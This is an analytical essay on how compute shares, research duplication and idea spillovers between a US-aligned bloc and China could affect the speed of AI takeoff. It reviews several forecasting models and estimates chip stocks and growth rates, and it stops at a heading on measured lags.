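The rival's research arguably matters little to the leader even when the two share everything, because researchers duplicate one another's work and a second bloc adds little to an already crowded field. In the equation, this means a low λ. When a leader with three quarters of the world's research gains access to the other quarter, its progress speeds up by 33% if λ = 1, by 19% if λ = 0.6 and by only 6% if λ = 0.2.

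The arithmetic is correct, but a lower λ requires a higher r, because historical data fix the product of the two, as the *Takeoff speeds report* points out. The leader's eventual shortfall depends only on that product, through the factor s^(λr). With human researchers and λr = 2.5, an isolated leader ends up 51% below the undivided path whether λ is 1 or 0.2. Duplication only changes how fast the shortfall builds up. After two years, it is 23% with λ = 1, 16% with λ = 0.6 and 6% with λ = 0.2.

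Over a takeoff of a few years, then, the argument has some force if λ is very low, but nobody seems to know whether it is. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 and say they know of no good evidence for any value. Economists do not even agree that λ is below 1. Kremer cites Simon Kuznets, who thought that a larger population makes each researcher more productive through closer contact and greater specialisation. Kremer also cites two theoretical models in which total research output grows faster than the number of people. According to Collins, Kremer's basic finding that technology advances roughly in proportion to population held when he allowed for both duplication and these benefits of scale.

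The argument also assumes that the two blocs duplicate each other's work as much as researchers within one bloc do, which may not be true. Laboratories with different chips, budgets and commercial aims tend to work on different problems, and a bloc short of computation has more reason to look for methods that use less of it. If the two blocs' research did not overlap at all, their progress would add up. With λ = 0.6 and shares of 75% and 25%, the smaller bloc would then add 52% to the leader's progress instead of 19%. In this case, duplication within each bloc increases the smaller bloc's relative contribution, because its researchers duplicate each other's work less than the leader's do.

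Conversely, if the smaller bloc spends most of its effort reproducing what the leader has already done, it adds almost nothing to the leader's progress, even if λ = 1 and it publishes everything. That would be a low σ in the leader's direction, which no estimate of λ would show.

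## Simulations and scenarios that treat the United States and China separately

Nobody seems to have published a two-bloc version of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, GATE, or the timelines model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation that estimates when AI will take over AI research. Several other studies treat the United States and China, or an unnamed leader and follower, as separate actors, but most of them focus on explaining how far apart the two will be rather than how fast the leader is moving.

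A study is relevant to frontier speed if changing the follower's chips and researchers, while holding the leader's fixed, changes the leader's rate of progress. Otherwise, the follower's resources affect only the gap between the two.

### A model of the gap

Sytsma (2026), of the research organisation RAND, comes closest to a two-bloc model of takeoff in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. He asks when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI, here AI that can replace human workers at any task) turns into lasting economic dominance. His model tracks three gaps between a leading and a following bloc: how good their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware they have. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so a hardware gap of 1.1 means the leader has three times the follower's capacity. If the two blocs own all the world's chips, the hardware gap equals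 ln[s ÷ (1 − s)], where s is the leader's share.

Once the leader's initial advantages have faded, the quality gap follows the equation

yearly change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × deployment gap

If the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away, a is negative, and at a = −0.14 half the gap closes in five years. If better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy, a is positive. The coefficient b measures how much a bloc learns from running AI on a large scale. A shortage of chips limits deployment, and higher income pays for more chips.

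For simplicity, Sytsma assumes that chips improve the quality of a bloc's AI only by letting the bloc deploy more AI. In Davidson's model, chips are also used to train the next system.

Frontier speed cancels out of equations like this one. If the leader's AI improves at a continuous rate of 100% a year and the follower's at 80%, the logarithmic gap widens by 0.2 a year, just as it would at continuous rates of 40% and 20%. Takeoff is far faster in the first case, but Sytsma doesn't need to distinguish the two to explain relative dominance.

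His highest value for a, 0.5, comes from a rough calculation that includes the spread of knowledge. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, a continuous rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast for the leader, an increase of three times the current rate. He also assumes that half of software progress counts towards quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains with the leader after the follower has copied what it can, which corresponds to a spillover of 0.75. Multiplying 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 gives about 0.5. Sytsma cites evidence for the share of progress that counts towards quality, but not for the share of the speed-up that the leader keeps.

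He also misapplies the result. The calculation gives the speed at which the logarithmic gap widens, but the equation multiplies that gap by *a*. The two agree only when the leader's AI is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that ratio, the simulated gap widens faster than the calculation supports.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn evenly from wide ranges. The blocs diverged in about 79% of them, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in about half. These percentages are weak evidence of how likely divergence is, because Sytsma drew *a* from between −0.3 and 0.5. Five eighths of the draws were therefore positive, and a positive *a* is enough to make the gap grow. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive *a*.

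The remaining 82 runs are more informative because their outcome depends on how the equations interact. In nearly all of them, the leader spent its extra income on chips, deployed more AI, learned from the deployment and earned still more, even though its technology kept leaking to the follower.

Sytsma also simulated a policy of denying the leader advanced chips and slowing its expansion, starting when the leader's income was five times the follower's. At medium strength, the policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 6% of the runs where *a* was positive and in 68% of the others. He represented the policy by changing five coefficients of the gap equations by amounts he chose. The results therefore don't distinguish between a slower leader and a faster follower.

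### Two national economies side by side

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) calculates absolute levels of national output for China and the United States, but not absolute levels of AI. In the fourth of its five models, AI agents produce goods and services independently of human workers. Their output depends on how many agents there are, how much of the country's capital they use and how efficiently they use it.

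That capital includes computing power, algorithms and data infrastructure. Qian and Liu set AI's share of national resources at 15% for the United States and 5% for China. They fix AI capability in advance as an S-shaped curve over time, so more chips cannot make AI improve sooner in either country. Fully mature AI gets only 20% more out of its resources than the earliest AI. They took the steepness of China's curve from the spread of the internet there between 2001 and 2011.

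In Qian and Liu's simulations, American output stays ahead, but once AI produces independently, China's output grows faster and might eventually overtake it. This result depends a lot on the inputs. China starts with about 150 million AI agents, which is Qian and Liu's estimate of how many people there use generative AI at work, and adds 5 million a year. The United States starts with 45 million and adds 1.5 million a year.

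In a further simulation, they hold the efficiency of American AI constant and let China's approach it along a curve fitted to test scores. The average American lead on four tests had fallen from 21.7% at the end of 2023 to 3.4% a year later. China catches up in the simulation because the fitted curve already does. Nothing that happens in China changes American output in any of the five models, so they fail the test for frontier speed. (Qian and Liu also quote an estimate that China has 39% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 31%, but they do not use it in their equations.)

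### Growth that depends on a bloc's own size

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), growth does depend on who belongs to which bloc. The essay, which describes itself as speculative, starts from the idea that after AGI a country can turn output into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, and so into more output. Growth then accelerates. Without trade or copying, each country's output Y follows

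Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is its initial output and k is the same for everyone. Output becomes infinite at t = 1/(k × Y₀), so a country that starts larger gets there sooner. If one country has 60% of world output and another has 40%, the smaller one has merely tripled its output by the time the larger one runs away.

Here the larger country's path depends only on its own output unless it trades freely with others. Forethought treats countries that trade freely as a single economic unit, so their combined output then counts. A bloc with 60% of world output that trades only within itself takes 1.67 times as long to reach runaway growth as a world that trades freely. The same factor, 1/s, applies to an isolated leader's software when AI does all the research and λ = 1. The leader's speed therefore passes the test only while the blocs trade.

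Trade also produces a threshold of 50% of world output for outgrowing the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter and could not do it alone, because the other three quarters could trade with one another and grow faster. The United States and its allies together already exceed half. The United States might also pass half on its own if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%.

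A bloc that stops trading has to replace what it used to buy. Forethought imagines that a sudden break could temporarily cut output everywhere to a third, and suggests that a country might accept this loss when economies double every year or faster. In its equation, however, the time left until runaway growth is inversely proportional to output, so it triples while output stays that low. The actual delay depends on how quickly the bloc rebuilds the missing industries, which the equation leaves out. The US-aligned bloc would probably lose less than most in chipmaking, because it includes the firms that make the most advanced chips and the machines for producing them.

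Forethought's main doubt about whether the leading country could outgrow the world is that followers can copy technologies without having to discover them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, even a published graph of how its performance rose with computation made similar systems easier to build. Customers who buy access to an AI model can also train their own models on its answers. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks this would most likely happen through a US-led coalition that extended today's chip controls.

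This kind of copying helps the follower catch up without slowing the leader. Preventing it would slow the leader, because its AI companies would lose foreign sales. Those sales could be very valuable, since most of the factories and workers that AI could make more productive are outside the United States.

The follower also benefits from time. Reproducing a capability tends to get cheaper after somebody has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads (Sytsma 2026, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*).

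A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on LessWrong replied that much of this copying would stop during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do the research and improve themselves quickly. No humans would know the secrets, so none could leak them, and a rival could not place a human spy among AI researchers in a data centre. This is plausible for leaks through staff, but less so for products that a rival can buy and examine. If both blocs closed themselves off, σ would fall in both directions, so the leader would also get fewer ideas from its rival.

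Trade economists have modelled how each bloc's productivity depends on ideas from the other, which the AI models mostly leave out. *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth and Innovation* divides the world into an eastern and a western bloc based on how similar countries' foreign policies are, and raises the cost of trade between them. Industries learn from what they buy, so a bloc that imports less from the other also receives fewer of its ideas. This makes the losses larger than the modest ones in conventional trade models. The paper is not about AI, where a researcher can learn from a published method without buying anything, so a trade barrier may block a smaller fraction of the ideas.

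### The compute argument in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of a race between the two countries, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, is a story rather than a model. It draws on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants and describes AI taking over AI research. In the story, China trails the United States by three to six months through 2028 and never quite closes the gap, even though it steals algorithmic secrets and finished models.

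AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends this lag with estimates of compute. The United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and AI Futures Project expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027. It estimates that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and that sanctions made compute about 60% more expensive for them. These figures imply that Chinese companies were buying about 16% as much compute as American ones. China's existing share is one fifth of the American share, which is close to that figure, so the assumption of constant shares is reasonable for those years, provided the spending estimate is right.

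A fivefold American advantage in chips leaves China only a few months behind because no company has all of its country's chips. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China starts in 2026 to pool two thirds of its chips in one national project, which amounts to 10% of the world's total. American chips remain split among companies, and the leading American project has 15–20% of the total, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

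*AI 2027*'s lag is a judgement, but it can be checked against these numbers. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as Epoch AI's measurements suggested, and both projects have the same algorithms, a 1.5-fold to twofold difference in compute amounts to a lag of two or three months, and a fivefold difference to about eight. The scenario's lag of three to six months is therefore consistent with the smaller difference if China's algorithms are another one to three months behind.

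In this calculation, China's pooling changes the gap but not the American project's own compute. More concentration at home would speed up the American project. If a project with 15–20% of the world's compute could use the full American 75%, it would gain six to eight months of progress at the same 12-fold rate. Adding all of China's chips to the American stock would increase it by a fifth and gain less than a month. On these figures, dividing compute among American companies holds back the largest training run far more than dividing it between countries.

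Kokotajlo wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that the project's wargames usually feature one leading company and a few close followers, because he expects large returns to scale in AI. He is also not confident that governments, rather than companies, will control AI development. If companies stay in control, the growth of a bloc's chip stock limits frontier progress only when one company holds most of that stock.

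### Research talent and leaking ideas

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people took it as evidence against the compute argument because it seemed to match the American frontier through efficiency rather than compute, as RAND's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* recounts. The AI Futures Project replies that early reports of a $6 million training budget were misleading, that the real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion, and that DeepSeek had bought many of its chips just before the sanctions took effect. It adds that comparable Western models offered better performance for their price. However, the two figures may measure different things, since a company's total investment is much larger than the cost of one training run.

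Critics also argue that China's larger supply of researchers could compensate for its shortage of chips. The AI Futures Project accepts, for the sake of argument, that China might have two to four times as much talent as the United States, but replies that compute would hold it back. In the project's takeoff forecast, 1,000 times as many researchers, all AI systems as good as the best humans, speed up progress only 25-fold, so it concludes that a twofold to fourfold advantage would barely matter.

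Its own figures imply otherwise. A 25-fold gain from 1,000 times the workforce means that progress rises with about the 0.47th power of the workforce, so twice as many researchers would make progress 38% faster and four times as many would make it 91% faster. The true effect could be smaller, because the AI researchers in the forecast are also better than the average human, or larger, because a chip shortage matters less when the workforce is small, but it is not obviously negligible in either case.

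A better reply is that algorithmic ideas spread between countries. The AI Futures Project observes that companies and countries constantly learn one another's methods by using rival models, reading papers and hiring staff, which keeps the leading American and Chinese companies within about a year of each other. A Chinese advantage in talent would then soon benefit American developers too, and they would still have more chips to use the ideas on.

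This reply implies that more or better-equipped researchers in China speed up the American frontier if their discoveries reach American laboratories. The AI Futures Project uses leaks only to explain why the gap is small, but in its account they are also the only way Chinese compute can speed up the frontier.

A stolen model gives the follower the leader's current capability at once, but the follower needs its own chips to run many copies of it and to train a successor. The theft itself doesn't slow the leader, but the leader's response may. In *AI 2027*, both countries tighten security, and the AI Futures Project warns that too severe a crackdown would slow research, for example because many researchers would quit if they were moved to a military base and their phones were banned. Fear of a capable rival could therefore slow frontier progress, even if none of the rival's ideas reached the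 leader.

### Energy, chips and the 2030s

China can add electricity supply more easily than the United States, and several commenters thought *AI 2027* underestimated this. The AI Futures Project answers that chips determine how much electricity AI needs, and that the United States can probably find enough for 2027 and 2028. It concedes that energy would favour China in the 2030s. An American power shortage would directly slow the American project, and so the frontier, even if China's chip stock stayed the same, because chips without electricity do not count towards a bloc's usable compute.

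The disagreement about China's domestic chips is mostly over when it will make them in large numbers. The Chinese company Huawei designs chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but has relied on TSMC for the wafers. China's own manufacturer, SMIC, produces fewer usable chips per wafer, and they perform worse. It also lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. One Huawei system needed about twice the wafer area and twice the memory to match Nvidia's equivalent. The AI Futures Project expects China to make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if sanctions are still weakly enforced, and in the late 2030s if the United States enforces them strictly and extends them to key equipment.

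If takeoff comes that late, the AI Futures Project agrees that China will be in a strong position. China starts with a fifth of the American compute stock in 2027, so to catch up by 2030 its annual growth factor would have to be 1.7 times the American one. If the American stock doubled every year, China's would have to grow 3.4-fold a year to catch up by 2030, or 2.4-fold a year to catch up by 2035. The largest Chinese project could catch up with the largest American one much sooner, since it starts with half to two thirds as much compute.

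The *Compute Forecast* from the Europe 2031 scenario assumes a much slower shift. China's share of compute, measured in gigawatts, rises from about 11% now to about 15% by 2031, in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. Because that share is an input to the scenario, it is not evidence of whether China's stock of compute will catch up.

As long as the United States has more AI chips than China, additional Chinese chips reduce the American share of the world's stock but not the number of chips that American developers have. Unless ideas flow between the blocs, the frontier advances at the same speed while the gap between them narrows. If China's stock overtakes the American one and Chinese developers pool their chips at least as well as American developers do, the largest training run moves to China. Once Chinese developers can pool no more of their chips, that run can grow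 only as fast as China's stock.

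## How much compute each bloc holds and how fast it grows

The AI Futures Project puts 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in the United States and 15% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) arrived at the same percentages by adding up the performance of the systems in its dataset, which number more than 500 according to the AI Futures Project. A list of supercomputers leaves out chips in smaller installations and machines that nobody has disclosed or discovered, and these gaps may be larger in one country than in the other. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch AI's data on AI clusters up to July 2025, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

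Estimates that Epoch AI published in 2026 start from chip sales instead and put China's share lower, between 5% and about 10%. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad raises it to roughly 14%.

### From chip sales to a stock of compute

A sales-based estimate multiplies three quantities for each type of chip and adds up the results:

compute stock = chips shipped × performance per chip × fraction still in use

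Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates the number of chips shipped mainly from the revenue that Nvidia and other vendors report, supplemented by analysts' estimates and press reports. Vendors record revenue when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so weeks or months can pass before a chip is running in a data centre. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year and the delay is three months, the stock in use is about a fifth smaller than the stock estimated from sales.

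Computing power is usually measured in *H100-equivalents* (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

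Published totals generally add up everything sold, which amounts to assuming that every chip still works. The error is small while the stock is growing quickly. When a stock grows 2.6-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up only 6% of it. In a stock that grows 1.9-fold a year they make up 15%, so the assumption flatters the slower-growing bloc. (A bloc that is short of chips also has more reason to keep old ones running.)

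By the end of 2025, vendors had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity of all chips sold to date rose 2.6-fold in a year, and that the capacity sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was faster before then, since an Epoch AI estimate puts the average since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. If the world's total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will pass 50 million H100e around the end of 2026.

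Measures of chip capacity other than arithmetic give different growth rates. Epoch AI also estimates how many requests the world's chips could serve at once when AI agents work through long tasks, which depends heavily on memory and on connections between chips. That number rose 4.6-fold in a year. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the estimate, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide about 73% of this capacity but only half of the 8-bit computing power. The report also describes a test on a real model in which one Blackwell system achieved about half the predicted throughput, so the 4.6 figure is less certain than the 2.6 figure.

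The 8-bit measure is a reasonable guide for training runs. The 4.6-fold figure may be more relevant to the number of AI researchers a bloc can run, which drives the feedback in Davidson's model. This measure would probably show the US-aligned lead growing faster, because Blackwell chips cannot legally go to China. But the 8-bit measure undervalues some chips that China already has. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which are slow at arithmetic but have plenty of memory bandwidth. Those count as only 224,000 H100e, although ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that an H20 may be better than an H100 for running trained models.

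### Location, owner and user

China's share of compute depends on the method of counting. For example, the American company Oracle and the Chinese company ByteDance are both involved in a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia. If Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance rents them, a count by owner assigns them to the United States, a count by location to Malaysia, and a count by user to China.

The narrowest count is by recorded owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, a share that had fallen over time. Google alone owned about 25%. The Chinese figure covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei but not from smaller Chinese makers, and it excludes smuggled chips. (The world total behind it was about 5% too high, as Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records, which hardly alters the share.)

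Smuggling makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000. The rest depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of all smuggling is detected. As a check, it estimated the volume of China's grey market from the number of sellers and the size of their deals. That method gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the method based on diversion cases. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because both ranges run from about 200,000 to around 2 million.

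ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, counted every route by which Chinese companies obtain compute:

- 460,000 H100e of foreign chips bought legally (90% range 395,000–570,000)
- 452,000 smuggled (193,500–1.35 million)
- 904,000 from Chinese makers (560,000–1.1 million)
- 1.03 million rented abroad (600,000–1.8 million)

China's total is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk analysis also reached 2.8 million by working backwards from the compute that China's AI industry seems to need. This approach is less precise than counting chips, according to ChinaTalk, so the match may be partly luck.

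A third, cruder check on the chips inside China comes from an official Chinese speech that a ChinaTalk reader pointed to. The speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations). If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips in the country. For 8-bit operations, it would be about 0.8 million.

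With a world total of 20 million H100e, the counts for the end of 2025 compare as follows:

| What counts as Chinese | Million H100e | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded purchases from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei | about 1.2 | just over 5% |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | 9% (7–14%) |
| All chips in China, as ChinaTalk counts them | 1.8 | 9% |
| Chips in China plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 (1.8–4.8) | 14% (9–24%) |

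Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e were commercially available to rent. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on rented chips because of the delay in sending data between China and the foreign data centre. One reader replied that this delay does not prevent training, and that China's restrictions on exporting user data matter more. The reader is probably right about the delay, since chips in a training run communicate mostly with others in the same data centre.

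Whether rented chips belong to China's bloc depends on who could cut them off. A Chinese company can use them today to speed up its research. But the owner could end the contract, or the US government could order it to, so China cannot rely on these chips as much as on its own.

Third countries pose the same problem for the US-aligned bloc. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises customs and production data showing that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% elsewhere. Some of that is in countries that clearly belong to the US-aligned bloc. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, for example, defines a "G7+" bloc of the G7 and the European Union plus South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel, but not the Gulf states, India or Malaysia.

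Malaysia's position, for example, is unsettled. It hosts data centres for both American and Chinese companies, and chips also appear to pass through it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling.

The larger bloc's share s is about 0.90 if all third countries count as US-aligned and 0.72 if none do. The higher figure is more realistic for now because American companies own many of the chips abroad. By Epoch AI's count, five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures exclude CoreWeave, xAI and all smaller American owners.

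### The rules behind the division

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips above limits on arithmetic performance and on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but almost the same arithmetic performance as the banned chips. Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them in a year. New rules in October 2023 banned these too, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. In December 2024 the United States also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips.

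In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports to most other countries. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before companies had to comply, so the rule never settled which bloc those countries' chips belonged to. In April the Commerce Department also began requiring a licence for H20 exports. The US lifted this restriction in July, but Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

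The largest relaxation of US export controls came on 8 December 2025, when the Trump administration announced it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had cleared for China (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). A rule issued in January 2026 allows case-by-case licences for chips up to the H200's level. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to a million chips. An H200 counts as roughly one H100e, so a million of them would have increased the stock in China at the end of 2025 by more than half.

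Few H200s seem to have reached China. ChinaTalk's spring 2026 count left out H200 orders because nobody had confirmed them. Licence applicants must show that the sales do not disadvantage American buyers, and must make the chips available for independent testing in the United States. China has also discouraged imports. Its regulators told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. In May 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market. The H200 licences were still in place in late November.

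American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent restricted chips abroad, subject to checks on the customer and the use. The Institute for Progress wants Congress and the administration to end these rentals. That would reduce China's compute faster than any export rule, because it would affect chips already in use.

### What China can make itself

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. The Wall Street Journal has separately reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, their combined computing power would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the share is 6%.

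Manufacturing explains most of the difference in quality. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best process in mass production, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its next chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in September 2026 that 26% of the chips on SMIC's 7-nanometre wafers work, compared with 90% at TSMC. As a result, Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit performance of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

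Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, and a system due at the end of 2026 links up to 8,192. Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Larger systems help most when the software places chips that exchange a lot of data close together, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia. The H100e figures may therefore overstate what Huawei's chips contribute to training. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

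Memory limits the number of chips Huawei can make. Before the December 2024 export controls, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of that year's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half use a slower kind of memory.

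The consultancy SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to start 100,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. With memory from CXMT and a smaller Chinese supplier, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, around eight times what Chinese high-bandwidth memory supports in 2026. Nvidia's output would grow only about fourfold over the same period, to nearly 100 million H100e.

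Huawei's total output would hardly rise in those two years, though, because Chinese memory would mostly replace the foreign stockpile. Output could grow faster afterwards. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028, but a bloc that went from 1 million to 12 million in two years would be increasing production about 3.5-fold a year.

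Other forecasts are more favourable to China. *Escape Velocity*, a report by the technology consultancy Futurum Group, forecasts that Chinese AI processors will be free of foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028. Its evidence includes the rise in Huawei's quarterly AI chip revenue from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025. This growth is a poor guide to independent production, since many of the chips contained silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI's case is stronger because it tracks memory supply directly, but it depends on SemiAnalysis being right about CXMT. Some signs point to faster progress. CXMT has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei has brought forward its Ascend 960DT by three quarters, to early 2027.

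Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's instead of 1%. The Europe 2031 scenario measures compute in gigawatts, which favours China because its chips use more electricity for the same computation.

The Institute for Progress forecasts that China will have access to 4.6 million H100e of compute in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, including foreign chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Rented compute would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e over the same period. About 65% of the 2027 total would be chips designed in the United States. The remaining 3.1 million H100e would be Chinese designs, about 3.4 times ChinaTalk's figure for the end of 2025. The forecast is compatible with Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's output because the forecast counts accumulated stock and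 other Chinese companies also make AI chips.

### Growth rates for the two blocs

Let gU and gC be the yearly growth rates of the US-aligned and Chinese compute stocks. China's recent growth is hard to measure because the estimates for different years come from different researchers. Excluding rented chips, the Institute for Progress estimates China's stock at 3.6 million H100e in 2026, twice ChinaTalk's estimate for the end of 2025. The institute's forecast for 2027 implies 1.9-fold growth with rented chips and 1.7-fold without them. A reasonable central value for gC is 1.9.

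China's compute stock would grow much more slowly if the country lost access to smuggled, imported and rented chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory in 2028. If other Chinese companies turn the rest into compute equally well, China produces about 1.5 million H100e that year, which would increase a stock of 4 or 5 million about 1.3-fold. A high estimate is that China matches the world's 2.6-fold growth. Its large technology companies could pay for that if they had access to the same chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) reports that their capital spending is growing by more than 80% a year, against about 76% for American companies, although from a much lower level ($102 billion against $764 billion in 2026).

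The US-aligned stock has to grow slightly faster than the world's, since China's grows more slowly. If China has a tenth of the total and grows 1.9-fold while the world grows 2.6-fold, the rest grows about 2.7-fold. The high value is the 3.3-fold average since 2022. The low value, 2.1-fold, is the rate at which Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise between 2026 and 2028. An electricity shortage could push growth towards the low value. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short by 2028.

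New deliveries also suggest that the American share is rising. According to Epoch AI data cited in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, the United States received 60–63% of new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The AI Futures Project's expectation that shares will stay constant through 2027 therefore looks too favourable to China, unless Chinese companies are renting much more compute than anyone has estimated.

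The central value of s, 0.90, fits both the location data and the Institute for Progress's figure of 4.6 million H100e out of a world total of about 50 million. The low value comes from counting only chips in the United States, and the high value comes from counting only recorded Chinese purchases as Chinese.

The two growth rates are linked. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates that three firms supply nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory and that one firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need. When these suppliers are at full capacity, an additional Nvidia chip for China means one fewer for the US-aligned bloc. A high gC therefore means a somewhat lower gU if it comes from imports, but not if it comes from production by CXMT and SMIC. The percentages in the table are continuous rates, as in Davidson's model.

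| Quantity | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, the US-aligned share of the world's compute stock, 2026 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| gU, growth of the US-aligned stock | 2.1-fold a year (74%) | 2.7-fold a year (99%) | 3.3-fold a year (119%) |
| gC, growth of the Chinese stock | 1.3-fold a year (26%) | 1.9-fold a year (64%) | 2.6-fold a year (96%) |

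## How fast AI methods and models pass between the blocs

Ideas may pass between the blocs more easily in one direction than in the other, so the spillover σ needs a separate value for each direction. σC is the fraction of US-aligned research that is as useful to China as its own, and σU is the fraction of Chinese research that is as useful to the US-aligned bloc as its own. The contribution of Chinese research to frontier speed depends on σU.

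Evaluators have often measured China's lag, which depends mostly on σC, but nobody seems to have measured σU. Most of the evidence is therefore about the direction of transfer that matters less for the frontier.

### Measured lags

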